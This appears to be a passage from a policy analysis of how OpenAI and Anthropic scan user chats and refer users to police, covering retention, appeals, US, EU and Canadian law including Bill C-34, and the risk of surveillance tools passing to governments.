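|---|---|---|
| 1. Written purpose | Policies allow the use of chats to prevent crime and misuse, and the companies can widen them alone | Partly |
| 2. Independent testing | Outsiders attacked Anthropic's weapons classifiers, but nobody has published a test for planned violence | Weapons only |
| 3. Measured mistakes, with limits | Anthropic published a rate for weapons, and neither company has for planned violence | Weapons only |
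| 4. A named official who answers for the system | Neither company has said who gives final approval for referrals | Not disclosed |
| 5. Outside approval | Police normally need a warrant to demand chats, but a company needs nobody's approval to scan or refer | Government demands only |
| 6. Little data, hidden names, deletion | Clio hides identities, but companies may keep flagged chats longer than others | Partly |
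| 7. Accurate, complete records | Companies search their own records, but OpenAI sent Brazilian police only half of a conversation | Partly |
| 8. Human decision before serious action | Staff read the chats before a referral | Yes |
| 9. A log of staff access that nobody can alter | Neither company has described one for chat reviews | Not disclosed |
| 10. Yearly independent audit | Neither company has published an audit of its flags or referrals | Not disclosed |
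| 11. Public reporting | Companies describe the process and publish some totals | Partly |
| 12. Redress | Banned users can appeal, but reported users have no published procedure | Bans only |

The companies do best on human review, which the National Research Council considered essential, and worst on safeguards that require someone outside the company to approve or check its work. OpenAI, for example, loosened its referral criteria and told the Canadian government afterward. The change may have been right, but the 2008 proposals would have required an agency to re-evaluate the system and get approval before making such a change.

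The lack of outside testing extends beyond police referrals. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature, found a lack of independent safety testing and incident reporting for commercial chatbots in general. The study focused mainly on emotional harm to users, but it also concluded from the history of social media that companies' voluntary commitments had largely failed to prevent harm. That history is a reason not to rely on voluntary safeguards for chat scanning.

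OpenAI has promised to publish safety reports from early 2027. These would give the public more information, and if they included the results of referrals, they would also supply some of the missing evidence on mistakes. They would not be an audit, because OpenAI would choose and check its own figures.

### How long a flagged chat lasts

Companies usually delete a chat within about a month of the user deleting it, but they may keep it longer if it has been flagged. Under the rules Anthropic published in 2025, it could keep a flagged conversation for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. OpenAI's rules that year set a 30-day limit for deleted chats, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. A false positive can therefore keep a harmless conversation on a company's systems long after the user deleted it.

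Outsiders can also override a deletion rule. In May 2025 a federal court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, and the order lasted about four months. Police can ask OpenAI to preserve the data from a single account. OpenAI's policy for government agencies (OpenAI, 2026) says the company will keep that data for 90 days on a valid request and for another 90 if the agency asks again.

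Quick deletion protects users, but it makes mistakes harder to correct. A user who contests a ban needs the company to have kept the chat that led to it, and an auditor needs examples of what reviewers dismissed. A company could balance these aims by keeping a record of each decision and a small random sample of chats, and deleting the rest. Keeping scores for seven years without the conversations behind them seems the worst arrangement, because nobody could check whether the scores were right.

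### Appeals and notice

A user who loses an account knows it and can appeal to the company. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act also requires hosting services, which store users' material, to give reasons when they close an account for breaking their rules.

Users may never find out that a company has reported them to the police. In its policy for government agencies, OpenAI promises to notify users before it discloses their data, unless notice is illegal or could be dangerous. When a court order prevents notice, the company tells the user once the order expires. But this promise covers only disclosures that a government demands, not referrals that OpenAI makes on its own initiative.

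Someone warned that the police are coming may hurt somebody or destroy evidence, which is a good reason not to warn him. That reason usually no longer applies once the police close the case. OpenAI could then notify the user, as it does after a court order expires, and let him ask for a correction. Without notice, a man the police quietly investigated and cleared cannot ask anyone to remove his name from their files.

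### Requests and referrals

An American agency that wants the content of someone's chats from OpenAI needs a warrant or its equivalent. A subpoena or court order is enough for other information about the user. The request must identify the account and the period it covers. In an emergency, an agency can request data without a warrant, but it must explain why there is no time to get one and how the data would prevent the harm.

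OpenAI serves users in most of Europe through an Irish company, so a French police officer would ordinarily have to go through the Irish authorities. Referrals can cross borders with much less formality. OpenAI's report about the Brazilian farmer reached the state police through the FBI, and no judge had to approve it.

OpenAI received 146 government requests for content and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, but made more than 200 referrals in the next three months. One request may cover several accounts, so the totals are not strictly comparable. Even so, chats probably now reach the police more often through the company's own decisions than through warrants, which are subject to stricter rules.

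### When an American company may volunteer chats

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally prohibits companies that carry or store the public's messages from giving the contents to anyone else. Suppose a reviewer at OpenAI reads that a user is planning to shoot his former boss. If the Act covers chats with an AI, the company can tell the police only under one of the Act's exceptions.

An emergency exception lets a company disclose messages to a government body if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The company may disclose only messages that relate to the emergency. Those would presumably include ChatGPT's replies to the user, so the exception does not explain why OpenAI left the replies out of what it sent to Brazil.

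Congress created this exception in October 2001 in the USA PATRIOT Act, its main response to the September 11 attacks. The original version required a reasonable belief that the danger was "immediate". A year later, the Homeland Security Act removed that word and required only a good-faith belief. OpenAI's public standard of an imminent and credible risk is therefore stricter than the law requires, and the company could lower it considerably without new legislation.

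The exception allows a company to make a report but does not require it to. OpenAI therefore did not violate the Act when it did not report Van Rootselaar in June 2025, though the lawsuits will test whether it had some other duty to warn. A company also does not violate the Act if it reports a novelist by mistake, as long as it acted in good faith.

The judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases left open whether the Act covers ChatGPT. If it does not, users would lose a little-known safeguard as well as the limits on disclosure. Every year the Attorney General must tell two committees of Congress how many accounts the Justice Department received emergency disclosures about, and summarise the reasons for disclosure in cases that it closed without charges. These reports would cover referrals to the FBI, which is part of the department, but not referrals to local police. They would contain something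 close to the information on outcomes that the public lacks, but the law does not require anyone to publish them.

### When private scanning becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the Supreme Court held that the amendment does not apply to a private person's search if the government had no part in directing it. OpenAI can therefore scan chats for its own reasons without a warrant, and the police can use what it finds.

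How far the police can go without a warrant depends on what the company's staff have already seen. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents could look at what the employees had uncovered. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known abuse images, but no employee had opened them. A federal appeals court in California held that the officer who opened the files needed a warrant. Appeals courts elsewhere have ruled the other way on similar facts.

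A reviewer who reads a flagged chat may save an innocent user from a referral. But under these cases, if she does refer him, the police can read the same messages without a warrant because she has already read them. If only the company's software had examined the chat, police in some parts of the country would have needed a warrant.

A company's search counts as a government search when the company acts as the government's agent, which can happen even if the government does not order the search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed but did not require railways to test some employees for alcohol and drugs. The Supreme Court still applied the Fourth Amendment, because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing and made clear that it wanted the tests done and the results shared with it. The Court then upheld the tests as reasonable,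 so a company's scanning could be lawful even if a court treated it as a government search.

Lower courts usually decide whether a company is a government agent by asking whether the government knew of the search and encouraged it, and whether the company had its own reasons to search. AI companies do have their own reasons, since they want to enforce their rules and avoid lawsuits. A law ordering them to look for threats would make it much harder to argue that they were searching for those reasons. Congress avoided this problem in its law on child abuse images, which requires companies to report the material they know about but states that they do not have to search for it. A similar law on threats would be easier to defend in court than compulsory scanning, but it would give companies a reason not to look.

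The amendment does little for innocent users in any case. Its main remedy is to keep evidence out of a criminal trial, and people whom the police visit and then clear never go to trial.

### American states and the European Union

American states have mostly regulated what a chatbot does during a crisis. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, by Gluck and Fryc (2026) of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, labels bills that require emergency reports to the police. In March, none of the 18 bills in its table had that label, including the six that were already law. JCOTS reported that 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July, so a later law may require such reports. But JCOTS found that the recent laws overwhelmingly concerned risks to users themselves, such as dependence, self-harm and delusions.

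Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act may already apply. It requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely. The threat does not have to be imminent, so the Act could require a report that OpenAI's public standard would not.

A chatbot that saves conversations arguably stores material for its users, but lawmakers wrote the Act mainly with websites and social networks in mind. If Article 18 does apply to chats, a company that finds a serious threat in Europe has less freedom not to report it than it has in the United States. The Act also forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor what users store. As with American law on abuse images, the duty to report depends on what the company knows, and the company does not have to search.

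### What Bill C-34 would require in Canada

The Canadian government introduced the Safe Social Media Act on 10 June 2026, four months after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge. *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) would create a Digital Safety Commission to supervise social media and chatbots. It would cover chatbots that are "capable" of simulating a sustained human relationship and that have enough users to meet a threshold set by later regulations. Geist (2026), a law professor, concluded in *Everything All At Once* that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would all meet the first condition.

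If a user in Canada told a chatbot that he was going to kill his former boss, Section 51 would require the chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct him to a crisis service where he could talk to a person. The same rule would apply if he mentioned suicide or self-harm. The company would not have to send the conversation to anyone. A mistake would cause only an unwanted interruption, so the software could make many mistakes and still be worth using.

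The bill treats the police separately, in three steps:

1. Section 17 requires the Commission to publish guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP and what information it should provide. The guidelines concern content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person.
2. Section 58 requires each chatbot company to disclose its own criteria for notifying the police, "if any", in a digital safety plan. The plan must also give the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances.
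3. A later review of the law would have to recommend whether to make notification compulsory.

No step requires a company to call the police. Geist wrote that the government had "resisted the post-Tumbler Ridge pressure" for compulsory reports and had chosen transparency instead. That is correct, but section 17 goes beyond transparency because a public authority would tell companies when they should report. The section does not mention imminence, so the Commission could recommend reporting people whom OpenAI's managers would not have reported in June 2025.

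The safety plans would provide some of the figures that outsiders need. The public would learn how many times a company had notified the police, a number OpenAI has disclosed for only one quarter. Only the Commission would see the circumstances of those notifications. The bill does not require a company to report how many users its software flagged, how many of them its reviewers cleared, what the police found or how many notifications were mistaken. The bill does address false positives in its rules on deepfakes. When the Commission judges a social network's deepfake labels, it must consider how well the network avoids labelling genuine recordings by mistake.

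Redress is also weaker for chatbots than for social media. A person whose post a social network removes as child abuse material or a non-consensual intimate image could contest the decision and have it reconsidered, but a chatbot user whom a company reported to the police would have no equivalent right. He could write to the Commission about the company's conduct if he knew that it had reported him.

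The bill is not yet law. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that a House of Commons committee had one more day of testimony to hear and would turn to amendments in the new year. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, said he was open to changes, and the government has a majority. The debate has focused on banning social media accounts for children under 16 and defining hate speech, so the rules on notifying the police may get less scrutiny than they deserve. Even if the bill passes quickly, it could take years for every part to come into force, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026).

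### Would penalties make companies report too many people?

A company that broke its duties under the bill could face a penalty of $10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A company that defied an order from the Commission could be fined up to $20 million or 5%. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal campaign group, argued in an article for the *Epoch Times* that vague duties and large penalties would push companies to send "false positives" to the police. He also argued that a company cannot interrupt every dangerous conversation without examining a vast number of lawful ones, and that users who know this will avoid subjects such as terrorism or their own mental health.

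Part of his argument depends on a misreading of section 51. The section requires the chatbot to direct the user to a crisis service, and the user decides whether to contact it. He wrote that it would make companies refer conversations to crisis services, which might include the RCMP. The bill also sets no penalty for failing to notify the police, because it creates no duty to notify them.

Neilson's argument about monitoring is stronger. Under section 12, companies do not have to search proactively for "harmful content", but the bill defines that term as seven kinds of material, such as content that incites violence. A user's private statement that he intends to kill his boss may not fit any of them, so section 12 might not exempt a company from checking chats for such statements. The chatbot could check chats itself as it answers, without storing a flag or showing the chat to an employee.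 But section 51 does not stop a company from storing the flag and using it for referrals as well.

The pressure to report too much could come from outside the bill. Once the Commission publishes guidelines on when a company should call the police, a victim's family could cite them in court as the standard a careful company would have met. A company that reported an innocent user would face no comparable claim under the bill. The guidelines could reduce this imbalance by also describing cases that companies should not report, such as clear fiction or anger with no sign of a plan.

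The government has responded that the bill balances safety against privacy. At the news conference announcing it, Miller pointed out that it does not apply to private messaging apps such as WhatsApp, as Cheng reported for Reuters. The exclusion for private messages covers features of social media and other online services but not chatbots, so it does not help chatbot users. Geist (2026) had warned in March that finding dangerous users would almost inevitably mean analysing private exchanges, which Canada's earlier online harms bill was designed to avoid.

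Under the bill, a company can avoid a penalty by showing that it took reasonable care. The Commission must consider privacy and freedom of expression when it writes the guidelines, and it must consult both the RCMP and the federal Privacy Commissioner. If it rejects the Privacy Commissioner's advice, it must tell him why. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's statement on how the bill relates to the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights that the bill affects. It explains that a law authorising a search must intrude on privacy no more than is reasonably necessary.

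Whether these protections work depends on rules that nobody has written. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reports that government MPs defended leaving so much to later regulations, and that one claimed settling every issue in the text would have taken 1,500 pages. Parliament could state in the bill how sure a company should be before it reports someone, without settling every other issue there.

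The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research centre, argued that the law should concentrate on how companies design their products, because reporting is a last resort that begins to work only when harm is already close. It noted that OpenAI had defended its silence about Van Rootselaar partly by citing the harm that unannounced police visits could do to young people. Better design might prevent some crises, but companies would still have to decide what to do about a user who has already described a killing.

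### The British Columbia privacy commissioner's order

The office of British Columbia's independent Information and Privacy Commissioner is investigating matters connected with the shooting and ordered OpenAI to produce documents. The Canadian Press reported on 30 October that OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. In a judicial review, the court would decide whether the office acted lawfully, not whether OpenAI should have reported Van Rootselaar.

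The dispute shows how little outside oversight there is at present, though OpenAI is entitled to challenge the order and companies sometimes have good reasons to protect users' data or legal advice. The table lists no regulator that routinely inspects referrals because none has published such an inspection. The commissioner began investigating after a single disaster and was still trying to obtain documents eight months after it happened. If the court upholds the order, an official whose job is to protect privacy could examine, from the user's point of view, how a company handles a flagged chat. The plaintiffs and the police have little reason to do that.

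### Could the tools or the data move to the government?

When Congress closed TIA, intelligence agencies took over some of its parts under new names. A government might want two things from chat scanning, the conversations and the software that searches them, and different barriers protect each.

The warrant is the main legal protection for the conversations. An American agency cannot normally demand everybody's chats from OpenAI, because the company requires each request to identify particular accounts. If the Stored Communications Act applies, OpenAI also cannot lawfully volunteer everybody's chats, since most have nothing to do with an emergency. If the Act does not apply, the protection against voluntary disclosure depends heavily on OpenAI's own promises, which it can change.

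These rules govern how a chat reaches the police but not what happens to it afterwards. The police could keep an innocent user's chats on file, as FBI field offices generally kept what they learned from the NSA's false leads. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published an agreement that requires the police to use a referral only for the danger it describes, or to delete the chats of someone they clear.

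Technical barriers are weaker for chatbots than for some other services. A messaging company can encrypt messages so that it cannot read them or hand them over in readable form, but a chatbot company ordinarily has to process a message in readable form to answer it. Its best technical protection is to delete chats quickly, so that it no longer has them if someone demands them later.

The scanning software would be easier to transfer to a government agency than the chats. One of Anthropic's tools for detecting weapons-related chats reads Claude's internal calculations, so it would not work directly on a database of emails. But an agency could run the emails through the same model, or write its own description of a threat and have another language model search for it. Anthropic built its nuclear classifier with a government agency, which supplied expertise so that the company could search its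 own service. Although the government was helping a company in that case, the collaboration shows that such tools are not confined to one sector.

Congress's 2003 ban on TIA covers that program, its components and its successors, and a court would be unlikely to extend it to commercial software that did not exist then. The 2007 reporting law is more relevant. A federal agency that used a language model to search databases for unknown terrorists or criminals, or paid a company to do so, would have to tell Congress but would not need permission.

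Bill C-34 would add some protection in Canada. The Commission would have to treat chats it received as confidential if the company had promised its users confidentiality, and courts generally could not admit them as evidence unless the Commission had disclosed them. The Commission could still disclose them if it decided this was in the public interest, and DLA Piper noted that the Commission's dealings with the RCMP raise questions about data privacy. The Commission would also have to specify what information a company should give the police. It could ask for the full threatening conversation, including the chatbot's replies, and nothing from the user's other chats. The bill does not give the Commission the power to make the RCMP delete that conversation after officers find the user harmless.
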